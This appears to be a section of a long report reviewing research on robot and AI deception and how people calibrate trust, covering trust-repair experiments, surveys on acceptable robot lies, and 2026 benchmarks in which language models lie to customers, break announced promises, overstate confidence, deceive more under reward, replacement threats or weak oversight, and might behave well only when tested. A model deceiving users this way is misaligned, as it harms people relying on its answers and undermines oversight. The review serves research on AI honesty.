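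Esterwood and Robert divide a robot's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which includes honesty. They tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could restore trust in a robot co-worker whose mistakes let people down three times. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an overview of this research, reports that after three failures no strategy had fully restored people's views of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials consistently worked worst.

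It is reasonable to rate a robot's ability lower after three mistakes, so a full recovery in those ratings would have suggested poor calibration. The lasting damage to ratings of its integrity is more surprising, since a mistake need not involve dishonesty. Some of the robot's replies may have added to the damage, because a robot that promises to do better and fails again has also broken a promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), reviewing other studies, describes one in which trust fell further after a second failure if the robot had made a promise after the first than if it had said nothing. People may also not have had time to regain trust before the robot failed again, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out.

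These results can't be compared directly with those from the driving simulation, because the tasks, stakes and questionnaires were all different. Sebo and colleagues' game comes closest to a direct comparison of accidental and deliberate betrayal, since the robot broke the same promise to every participant and only its words made this look like an accident or a choice. Participants retaliated more when it looked like a choice. In the questionnaire after the game, the effect of the robot's apology or denial depended on whether participants thought it had broken the promise by accident or by choice.

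Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, give some reason to think that deliberate harm damages a different kind of trust. A robot and a participant worked as a team in a guessing game, with a chocolate as the prize. After building up trust, the robot became mean or began playing against its teammate, then apologised and behaved well again. Ratings of moral trust fell sharply when the robot misbehaved, while trust in its performance showed no statistically significant change. Overall trust rose again after the apology and good behaviour.

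Technical problems forced Jelínek and Fischer to discard ten of their 24 participants, and the remaining 14 are too few to rule out a real fall in performance trust. The good behaviour came with the apology, so either could have produced the recovery. Participants also had only one session, which gave them little time to see whether the good behaviour would last.

In most of these experiments, researchers had also written the robot's lines in advance, and in several a hidden operator controlled it. The robot could not adapt its excuse when an angry participant argued back, as Robovie's students did. A system that composes its own replies could look for an explanation that a particular person would accept. If it found one, researchers who measured trust afterwards would count the result as repaired trust.

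## Surveys of which machine lies people accept

In a survey, researchers can tell people what information a machine had, what it said and who benefited, then ask whether its behavior was acceptable. People who have just lost a prize to a lying robot, by contrast, judge it while upset and often without knowing whether the deception was deliberate. Survey answers measure stated tolerance, not how the same people would treat a machine that lied to them.

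### A comforting lie, a hidden camera and feigned pain

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked almost 500 people recruited online to each judge one of three stories. Each story illustrates one of the types of robot deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher: deceiving people about the outside world, hiding an ability the robot has, and faking one it lacks.

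In the story about the outside world, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home-care robot when her husband will be back. The robot says he will be home soon, but he died about three years ago, which Maria cannot remember. In the story about a hidden ability, Alex rents a holiday house with a robot housekeeper that secretly records video while it cleans. In the story about a faked ability, a robot and a shop worker called Anita are carrying a couch when the robot says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." The robot cannot feel anything, but Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

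Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive it was. They then explained in writing how they would justify the robot's actions and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| | Lie to Maria | Hidden camera | Feigned pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean approval (−100 to 100) | 23 | −75 | −39 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
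| Offered a common justification | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Named a deceiver besides the robot | 22% | 80% | 26% |

The lie to Maria and the feigned pain seemed about equally deceptive to participants, but average approval differed by 62 points. How deceptive people find a robot's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether they will accept it. Approval ratings for the lie to Maria still varied widely enough that a fair number of participants must have disapproved of it.

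Most of those who justified the lie to Maria said that it prevented harm, and the rest said that it spared her feelings. Almost everyone who justified the feigned pain said that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. That seems to have been a weaker excuse, perhaps because another worker ended up doing the robot's job. For the camera, 23 people suggested security and 15 suggested checking the quality of the cleaning. Participants made up these excuses because the researchers asked for a justification, so the excuses do not show what people would accept from a robot. The 58 people who said that nothing could justify the camera provide stronger evidence, since they said so even though the question invited them to find an excuse.

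Most participants who read about the camera blamed someone besides the robot. Of 161 people, 111 said the property's owner or manager had been deceptive, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In Maria's story, 36 people named a programmer or developer. In the shop story, only one person named the researchers who had put the robot there to study how workers adjusted to it. People may look for a human deceiver mainly when they can see who gains, as with a camera in a rented house.

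In each story, between 20% and 23% of participants answered "not sure". Rosero and colleagues had expected participants to be especially unsure about the robot's complaint, because scholars disagree about whether a robot's feigned feelings are deceptive.

The design's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that each type of deception appeared in only one story. Secret filming invades Alex's privacy as well as deceiving him, and some people would object to a camera even if a notice on the door disclosed it. A hidden camera that detected whether Maria had fallen might have won more approval than a lie told to sell her something. The ratings therefore do not show that people generally mind hidden abilities more than false statements.

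Maria's story also leaves the robot few honest options. If it ignores the question, she will probably ask again, and it cannot consult her doctor every time. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for AI systems that do not lie, points out that a truthful system can decline to comment on some matters if it does so consistently enough that the refusal reveals nothing. Some participants who approved of the lie might have preferred the robot to change the subject, but they could not choose that.

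### Whether a robot can lie

These ratings would mean little if people saw a robot's false statements only as malfunctions. In *Can a robot lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer tested this by asking 399 participants whether a robot intended to deceive, whether its statement was a lie, and whether they would blame it. The lies had no benevolent purpose. On all three questions, participants judged the robot much as they judged a human who did the same thing.

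A story can make clear that a false statement was deliberate, but people dealing with a real machine usually have to guess. When a robot falsely announced that it had won at rock-paper-scissors, players took the false claim for a malfunction. Kneer's result therefore shows that people can think of a robot as a liar, but not how often they would do so when a machine tells them something false.

### Lies that help a team

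A machine might also mislead a colleague because doing so helps them both. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine two rescuers searching a building after an earthquake, with little bandwidth for messages. In one scenario, a rescuer falsely reports that an area is already clear so that the other will search elsewhere. In another, a rescuer explains an odd route by falsely saying that a particular door is blocked, which is quicker than listing all the rubble that is really in the way. In the last, a rescuer without the key to a door says nothing but blocks the other's path, so that the other has to open that door.

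About a third of the participants imagined misleading a human teammate, a third judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. Overall, participants judged a robot misleading a human almost the same as a human doing it. They were more comfortable misleading a robot, and about 60% approved of giving it the false explanation.

In every group, opinion split into two camps, so an average would describe few people well. Participants disagreed about the false report that an area was clear, whoever sent it. A true explanation that the rescuer had thought of only afterwards was much less controversial, and only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it.

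The researchers also asked whether each deception would still be acceptable if the teammate was likely to find out. Approval of the false explanation and of the blocked path fell, although participants remained fairly positive about misleading a robot. Approval that depends on secrecy is a poor basis for a public policy, because announcing that its robots tell useful lies would put a company's customers on their guard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a similar point by the philosopher Sissela Bok, that placebos work only while patients trust their doctors and stop working as the deception becomes common knowledge.

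Each group had only about 50 people, so chance could easily produce differences of ten percentage points. Participants were also told that the deception improved the team's performance, so they didn't have to consider how it might go wrong. In a real rescue, a false "all clear" could leave someone under the rubble. In a later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe that white lies help to hold human society together, but still consider it unclear whether people want AI agents to tell them.

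A larger survey also suggests that people are fairly relaxed about humans deceiving machines. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to each rate some of 100 uses and treatments of AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Lying to one's own AI assistant about one's preferences scored 3.9, close to neutral, although 71% of those who rated it called it dishonest. Using AI to make a dating profile more attractive, which could mislead other people, scored 3.2.

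People were less accepting of uses of AI that seemed dishonest, even after the researchers controlled for the uses' perceived risks, benefits, unnaturalness and effect on accountability. For uses by organisations, a practice everyone considered dishonest would score about 2.3 points lower, according to their model, than an otherwise similar one nobody considered dishonest. However, none of the 100 items described an AI lying to its user. People with more experience of a use also tended to accept it more and consider it less dishonest. Experience may make people more tolerant, or people who think a practice is dishonest may avoid it.

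### Why people might expect honesty from a machine

Cheap-talk theory suggests that one reason to believe a machine is that it seems to have nothing to gain by lying. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people saw AI this way in experiments about companies that could make more money by breaking ethical rules. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking that it followed such rules. Their suspicion of ulterior motives was 3.0 for the AI and 4.4 for the human on a seven-point scale.

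In another experiment, 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Some read that the company needed someone to enforce existing rules, and the others read that it needed someone to decide the rules. When the researchers asked whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results, and why, 35% of the first group mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the second. Even the first group slightly favoured the person on average.

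The presumption in the AI's favour was easy to weaken. In an experiment with 601 people, telling some of them that the AI or human in charge had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines raised suspicion of the AI from 2.9 to 4.8 and of the human from 3.6 to 5.3. Nyilasy and colleagues had hoped to show that lower suspicion of AI explained why participants preferred to buy from companies that used it. If so, the preference should have disappeared once participants suspected the AI and the human equally. But they still suspected the AI somewhat less, and their preference for it hardly changed, so the test was inconclusive.

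Enforcing labour rules is also different from answering a customer truthfully. A chatbot may have no interests of its own and still follow instructions from a bank that wants to sell a particular fund. People who reason that a machine has no motive to lie may overlook its owner's motives.

In opinion polls, most Americans express little trust in AI, which seems to conflict with the idea that people expect honesty from machines. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 58% did not trust AI much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,585 people by Noble Predictive Insights, which asked about trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased information" about politics and current events. Among voters, 29% answered "not very much" and 28% "not at all". AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036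 adults in July and August, found that only 20% consider it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

These questions are mostly about accuracy, and none are about whether an AI would lie. Someone can believe that a chatbot isn't trying to deceive them and still expect it to be wrong. The word "unbiased" comes closest to addressing motives, but people might blame bias on an AI's makers or the data they used. People also have to decide for themselves what "AI" refers to. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

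### What users do after false answers

Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received answers from ChatGPT that they considered deceptive. They use "banal deception" to mean false or misleading output, whether or not the system intended it. Much of it would count as error under this report's definitions. The most common complaints were oversimplification (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual inaccuracies (40%). Only 16% reported fabricated stories.

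After these experiences, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. People who thought it was worth talking to were more likely to keep using it. Half of the participants blamed its designers or creators for misleading answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users.

The researchers also interviewed 12 of the participants in early 2024. Eight had cut back on using ChatGPT for the task in which it had misled them, while three carried on as before because their tasks were simple and mistakes were easy to spot. Most decided whether to check an answer based on the stakes. This is sensible, but it works only if the user can check. One solicitor admitted that he would accept answers on unfamiliar subjects as true.

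Four interviewees trusted ChatGPT less after its mistakes. Others, including two who had started out sceptical, came to trust it more as they discovered what it was good for. They may have learned to rely on it for some tasks and not for others, which could bring their trust closer to its actual reliability even though their overall trust rose. The interviews cannot confirm this, because nobody compared the participants' trust with how often the answers were right.

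Most interviewees did not think ChatGPT had meant to deceive them. One, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." They were therefore mostly tolerating mistakes, and might have reacted differently to evidence that the system had misled them on purpose.

Zhan and colleagues' choice of participants also affects the figures. All of them had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. This excluded anyone who had given up on it earlier, so 7.3% is probably too low an estimate of how many people stop. The survey also excluded people who had believed false answers without noticing. None of the 12 interviewees had suffered serious harm, and someone who had lost money or fallen ill might be much less forgiving.

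### Machines that pose as people

Companies have a reason to hide that a customer is talking to a chatbot, because customers tend to respond worse once they know. In one experiment, 155 people read about a company whose telephone chatbot sounded just like a human. Some read that the company would tell callers they were talking to a chatbot, some read that it would not, and others read nothing about disclosure.

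Participants considered the secretive company less ethical than the other two. They also trusted it less than the open company, but not significantly less than the company whose policy they did not know. One explanation is that openness raised trust more than secrecy lowered it. Another is that participants who received no information assumed the company would be secretive.

The disapproval extended to the company's staff. In related experiments, people playing the role of employees were more likely to say they would leave if a manager expected them to hide the chatbot from customers. Professional recruiters were less willing to hire a candidate whose previous employer had hidden its chatbots, and they offered the candidate about 1,060 yuan less a month. The researchers had told all of these participants about the deception. A real caller who never finds out cannot disapprove, so such reactions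 will deter a company only if it expects to be exposed.

In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months to test how persuasive they were. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Members who post an opinion on the forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

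Many members reacted angrily. The moderators pointed out that the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had agreed to be in an experiment. Reddit condemned the study and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish it.

Members had rewarded the comments when they believed people had written them, so the later anger was about the deception, not the quality of the arguments. It is unclear which part of the deception people minded most. They would also have been outraged by a human who invented a rape to win arguments, or by a study that used only human writers and told nobody. The protests also came from people who felt strongly enough to post, who may not have been the ones who awarded the deltas. Researchers could find out how common each objection is by describing the experiment to a random sample of users, varying whether the author was an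 AI, whether it invented a life story and whether members had consented.

### Disapproving and carrying on

Many people use AI even though they say they do not trust it. In YouGov's poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% were in both groups. Regular users may not be distrustful, since the 23% who use AI regularly could all be among those who trust it. Use is growing while suspicion remains common. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to AP-NORC, and Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information.

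People are often thinking of different tasks when they answer a poll and when they open a chatbot. Fortune (2024) interviewed Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about an election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said. He could read and correct the emails himself, so he didn't need to rely on ChatGPT to be truthful in them.

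The threshold rule described earlier shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks 60% of a chatbot's answers are good. If a good suggestion for an email saves her ten minutes and a bad one wastes one minute, trying suggestions saves her time on average as long as more than one in eleven is good. If a wrong answer about her medicine would harm her nine times as much as a right one would help, she should act on it only if she is more than 90% sure it is right. She could tell a pollster that she does not trust AI, use it every day and still ignore its answers about her medicine, all while believing that 60% of its answers are good.

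People who say they disapprove of a machine's lie may also be blaming someone other than the machine. A person who blames a company for its misleading chatbot may keep using the chatbot because she finds it useful or has no other way to reach customer service. Her disapproval may not protect her, since people can dislike AI advice and still be influenced by it.

Approval of a lie can also be a poor guide to whether people would trust the robot afterwards. Maria's daughter might accept the robot's lie about her father and still doubt its report that her mother has eaten. The participants who judged Maria's story never had to rely on the robot. To test whether their judgements predict their behaviour, researchers would have to let the same people use a robot that had told such a lie and see whether they believed what it said next.

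## Whether the findings show how far to trust AI systems

It is tempting to turn these experiments into advice for people who use chatbots. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. People misjudge possible deceivers in known ways.
2. Their expectations of honesty cause the misjudgement.
3. The AI systems now in use resemble the deceivers in the experiments.
4. Users should therefore correct their trust in a known direction.

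If the argument worked, a public campaign could tell people to trust AI less (or more) and expect them to make better decisions.

### What people get wrong, and why

The experiments largely show that people are bad at telling true messages from false ones when they know little about the subject, but the results differ on whether people believe too much or too little. Savers took a chatbot's advice to choose the worse of two funds, while Diplomacy players were more suspicious of Cicero than of one another, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments than they did. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers believed too much at some points in the game and too little at others. Advice to trust less would have helped the savers, but it would have made those receivers do worse in the ordinary rounds, where they were already too suspicious.

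If expectations cause these errors, changing what people expect should reduce them, and sometimes it does. In Ettinger and Jehiel's study, receivers grew warier of the important round after meeting a sender who saved his lie for it. But investors who learned of a bank's financial interest followed its chatbot's advice as readily as before. They may not have expected more deception after the disclosure, or they may have expected it but had no way to act on it. For example, someone who knows that a fifth of an adviser's statements are false may still be unable to tell which ones.

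A proper test would randomly assign listeners to be told different rates of lying, confirm that they believed the rate they were told, and record their belief in true and false messages separately. None of the adviser experiments described earlier did all three.

### How the games differ from daily use

The claim that AI systems resemble the deceivers in the experiments is weakest when the experiments use bluffing or hidden-role games. The table compares typical games of these kinds with everyday chatbot use.

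| Feature | Typical game | Daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to deceive | The rules allow it, and players know | Users have usually agreed to nothing of the kind |
| Sender's incentives | Often stated, or easy to work out | Hidden in training and in the owner's instructions |
| Feedback | Often after each round | Only when the user can check or sees the result |
| Stakes | Points or a few dollars | From a clumsy email to health and savings |
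| Listeners per sender | One or a few | Possibly millions |

The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so a player's suspicion during the game reveals little about how she would treat a chatbot's answer about her pension. The adviser experiments are closer to daily use because participants had only a mild warning or none, but the researchers had usually instructed the models to mislead. Those experiments show how people respond when a chatbot's owner decides to deceive them, but not how often owners do so.

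Users would probably learn to doubt a bad adviser more slowly than games with feedback suggest. Even in the persuasion quiz, people had to know some of the answers before they could notice Claude's errors. A saver who follows a chatbot's advice about which of two funds to choose may never find out how the other would have done. The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict, because higher stakes give the user a reason to be careful but may also give the chatbot's owner more to gain from misleading her.

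The number of listeners matters because users of one model share its errors. If a million people each ask a different human adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 20,000 people will get a wrong answer, give or take a few hundred. If they all ask one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody is misled and a 2% chance that everybody is. The average harm is the same, but in the second case, checking with a friend who asked the same model doesn't help. Real models vary their answers, so daily use lies between these two cases. Shared errors are also easier to correct, since one person who finds the mistake can warn everyone else. Experiments that give each participant a separate conversation can measure the average harm, but not the risk of everyone being wrong together.

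### How honest models are when honesty costs them something

Whether people trust AI too much depends partly on how often it deceives them. Several tests from 2026 gave models a reason to mislead and recorded what they did, but none had human listeners.

| Setting | Models tested | Who or what received the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a bias | 8 | Simulated: a statistical program |
| Agent paid for each task it wins | 1 | Simulated: a user who follows a mathematical rule |
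| Public promises | 9 | Nobody: the other players were lines in the prompt |
| Customer service | 18 | Simulated: an AI customer |

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) accept simulated partners as a way to find failures but not as a substitute for evidence from people about trust. The tests are therefore better evidence about the models' honesty than about how people respond to it.

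Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, where the adviser knows a true number between 0 and 1. The models tended to state the true number plus their bias, whereas theory predicts that they would reveal only a range. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

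Whether this counts as honest depends on the receiver. The statistical program had learned to subtract the bias, so it recovered the true number. If the true number was 0.30 and the bias 0.12, a person who took the message literally would choose 0.42, exactly as the adviser wanted.

The adviser also scored better against this program by revealing everything. With a bias of 0.12, it lost 0.014 points a round on average this way, while it would have lost about 0.050 with the vague messages recommended in theory. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do where vague messages score better.

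*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a situation in which an agent can gain by misleading the user. The user can do a task herself or pay the agent to try it. The agent knows how likely it is to succeed, reports high or low confidence, and keeps the fee even if it fails. Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a two-round version, there is no equilibrium in which the agent always reports honestly. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute each failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation.

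They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, but also on 56% of those it would probably fail. In a further test, the model had to judge its own chances on mathematics questions. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it.

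A user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of the benefit she could have had from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss, because the model describes many easy and hard tasks in the same way and even she couldn't tell them apart. These figures were calculated for idealised users, and real people could do better or worse than the user who believed the reports.

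In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six games. The prompt included what the model had publicly announced it would do, and the model then chose its actual move. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29% for the smallest Qwen model tested to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That is weak evidence that the models' own promises are worthless. The researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout. Some of the broken announcements also hurt nobody. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who says they will go but stays away from a crowded bar may be helping the others. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, compared with 38% when their gain came at the group's expense.

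Shi and colleagues also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A company that searched its system's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss cases like these.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the test closest to ordinary use. Each model played a customer-service agent for a company that would profit by denying customers what they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked a neutral question to confirm that the model knew the right answer, which ruled out ignorance if it later denied the refund. The models lied in about 24% of these conversations on average when given only the business incentive, and in about 69% when the company's instructions told them to deny the claim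 and invent a reason.

The models differed greatly from one another, which the averages do not show. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied under the incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. A customer who believes four out of five service agents would therefore trust DeepSeek-V4-Pro too much and GPT-5.5 too little. No single correction would suit both systems, even if researchers knew exactly how readily people believe what they are told.

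Among the 11 models that lied most, the simulated customer caught 72% of lies under the incentive when she began with low trust and 32% when she began with high trust. The difference arose largely because the researchers had programmed the more trusting customer to check less, so it cannot show how much real customers would check.

### When to check an answer

The threshold rule described earlier gave a listener two options, to act on a message or ignore it. Often she can also check it first. If p is the probability that the answer is false, L is the loss from acting on a false answer and c is the cost of checking, then checking pays on average when:

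p × L > c

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are false, a false answer would cost the user $500, and checking an answer costs $3. Without checking, her expected loss is 2% of $500, or $10 per answer, so checking saves her $7 on average. If a false answer would cost only $100, the expected loss would be $2, and checking would cost more than it saves. These figures assume that a check catches every false answer, but in the $500 case checking is worthwhile as long as it catches more than 30% of them.

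The rule can fail badly if the 2% comes from answers unlike the one the user is deciding whether to check. Suppose she has checked hundreds of everyday replies, which nobody had a reason to falsify, and found 2% of them false. She now asks about an investment on which the chatbot's owner earns a commission. An independent adviser would charge $20 to check the reply. Using the 2% rate, she calculates that skipping the check has an expected loss of $10, so she decides not to pay. But if the system deceives people 40% of the time when this much money is at stake, the expected loss is $200, and skipping the check is a serious mistake.

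Even with a longer record, she might not notice that the system gives false answers more often when the stakes are high. If one answer in 100 is high-stakes, the overall share of false answers is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%, which she could easily mistake for 2%. The effect is the same as with a liar who tells the truth on small matters to gain her trust, even if the system never planned to gain it.

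Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, measured how much such rates can change. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents, in fields such as clinical medicine and financial compliance. The two versions of a task differed only in whether the agent faced an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting goals. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2.2% of the neutral versions and 36.8% of the versions with an inducement. At the higher rate, the expected loss in the investment example would be $184.

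Inducements also changed which models looked most honest. Grok 4.5 deceived less often than Claude Sonnet 5 in the neutral tool-use tasks (6.0% against 11.1%), but more often when there was an inducement (54.8% against 36.2%). Someone worried about deception when there is an inducement could pick the worse model if she chose by their everyday record.

In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, models actively deceived in 50% of cases with no added incentive, 56% with a reward and 68% under pressure. The higher figures do not show how often these systems deceive users, because the tasks were designed to tempt the models. Even the rate with no added incentive depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

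How much a user has at stake may also be a poor guide to the risk that she will be deceived. A question about a dangerous medicine, for example, may matter enormously to her but give nobody a reason to lie. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, the speaker could admit that a colleague had done the work he was being praised for, but would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first, and tended to favour it less often as the loss grew. That loss fell on the person deciding whether to be honest, not on the person he might deceive. A user should therefore ask what the system or its owner would gain by misleading her, as well as what she could lose.

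Yuan and colleagues also found that when they reworded the dilemma or asked again, deceptive choices were much more likely to change than honest ones. Asking a chatbot the same thing twice might therefore be an easy partial check. But these models were recommending what someone else should do, and a chatbot instructed to promote a fund could do so every time.

A user who has no good estimate of p can instead calculate how high it must be to justify a check. A $20 check against a $500 loss is worth buying if the chance of a false answer is above 4%, so she need only decide whether it could plausibly be that high. In *DecepEval*, the rate was above 4% for all nine models in all three kinds of task once they had an inducement. If 1,000 people have received the same answer, they can also split the cost of a single published check and pay two cents each.

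### Trusting a tool, an agent or a company

Mirsky and colleagues say designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. People who agree with this can still disagree about what, if anything, a chatbot's user should trust.

One view is that a user should merely rely on an AI system, as she would on any well-tested tool. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" suits this view because he wants it to make predictions without being an agent. Its user would need to know its error rate for her kind of task, and it would make no sense for her to feel betrayed by a wrong answer. However, an error rate holds only under the conditions of the test, and the agents in *DecepEval* behaved much like a thermometer that gives a different reading when somebody would profit from it.

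On another view, some AI systems are agents with commitments, so users can properly trust them. Anthropic wants Claude, the AI system it develops, to be like a "brilliant friend" with the knowledge of a doctor or lawyer. If so, users need evidence that the system keeps its commitments even when it would benefit from breaking them. A promise from the system is poor evidence, since any system can easily make one. A record like GPT-5.5's in the customer-service test is better evidence, because the model told no lies there even when instructed to.

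Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the choice between these views limits what people can say about AI. They tie honesty to trust and hold that trusting something is one way of treating it as a person, so the concept of honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. They take no position on whether any AI system qualifies. They object that Bengio wants his system to be safe both because it is honest and because it is not an agent, and they think he should call it reliable rather than honest.

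The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer one reply. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an artefact's function can give it obligations. A chatbot built to inform patients would then breach an obligation if it misinformed them, whether or not it was a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the relevant sense, but accept that if it could, their account of honesty would apply to such systems.

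A more persuasive reply does not depend on obligations. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) adapt a definition from research on animal behaviour, which counts a signal as deceptive if it is untrue and the sender benefits when the receiver acts on it. They tested 18 models, mostly older ones, in games where a model could send a false message about its move. The models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. A user has reason to care about that pattern even if there is no person behind it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues could call it unreliability, but users would still need to distinguish it from ordinary error. A system's everyday answers can show how often it makes mistakes, but not how often it will mislead someone when doing so is profitable.

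Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also argue that AI's norms of honesty are unclear because its social role is unsettled. They compare human roles to support this. In court, a lawyer may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, though the same silence could be dishonest in another setting. A creationist who teaches evolution is not being dishonest in class, but she would be if she gave the same answer to a friend who asked what she believed. People use chatbots as friends, legal advisers and therapists, sometimes within one conversation. If a system mistakes a desperate person's question for an academic one, a true answer could do terrible harm. Anthropic's "expert friend" role does not solve the problem, since nobody has held that role before and it has no settled norms.

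Familiar roles differ mainly in what they allow a speaker to withhold. A customer-service agent may not invent a refund policy, and even the creationist teacher tells her pupils accurately what the scientific evidence supports. An AI system in any role could therefore follow a minimum rule of never misrepresenting the facts to someone who is relying on them, unless both sides know that they are playing a game or telling a story. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues mention that Anthropic's published principles for Claude already set a higher standard of honesty than people usually apply to one another.

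Such a rule would settle the customer-service cases but not how much to tell a frightened patient. It would also forbid the home-care robot's lie to Maria about her dead husband, which survey participants approved of on average.

Another view is that users should direct their trust at the people behind the system. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) treats trust in AI as trust in the relationships that the AI mediates, such as those with developers, the companies that deploy their systems, and lawmakers. On this view, if a design encourages people to rely too much on a chatbot and this leads to deception, the designers have violated norms of honesty and respect. The view does not depend on whether a chatbot is a person, because companies can make commitments and be held responsible for breaking them. It also fits the finding that ChatGPT users blamed its makers for misleading answers more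 often than they blamed the chatbot.

However, the company that develops a model often does not write its instructions. In the customer-service test, Claude Sonnet 5 lied in under 2% of conversations when it had only a business incentive to lie, but in more than a third when its instructions told it to. A customer who rightly trusts Anthropic may still have no reason to trust a shop that uses its model. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* adds that many users have little choice or recourse.

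Outside evaluators could do some of the checking that individual users lack the resources to do, and one test can serve everyone who uses the same model. The test would help a customer only if it used the company's real instructions and covered cases in which the company gains by deceiving her. The evaluators would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions changed. If they published only an average from neutral questions, she could make the same mistake as the investor who relied on the 2%. A system that recognised the test might also behave well only while it was being tested.
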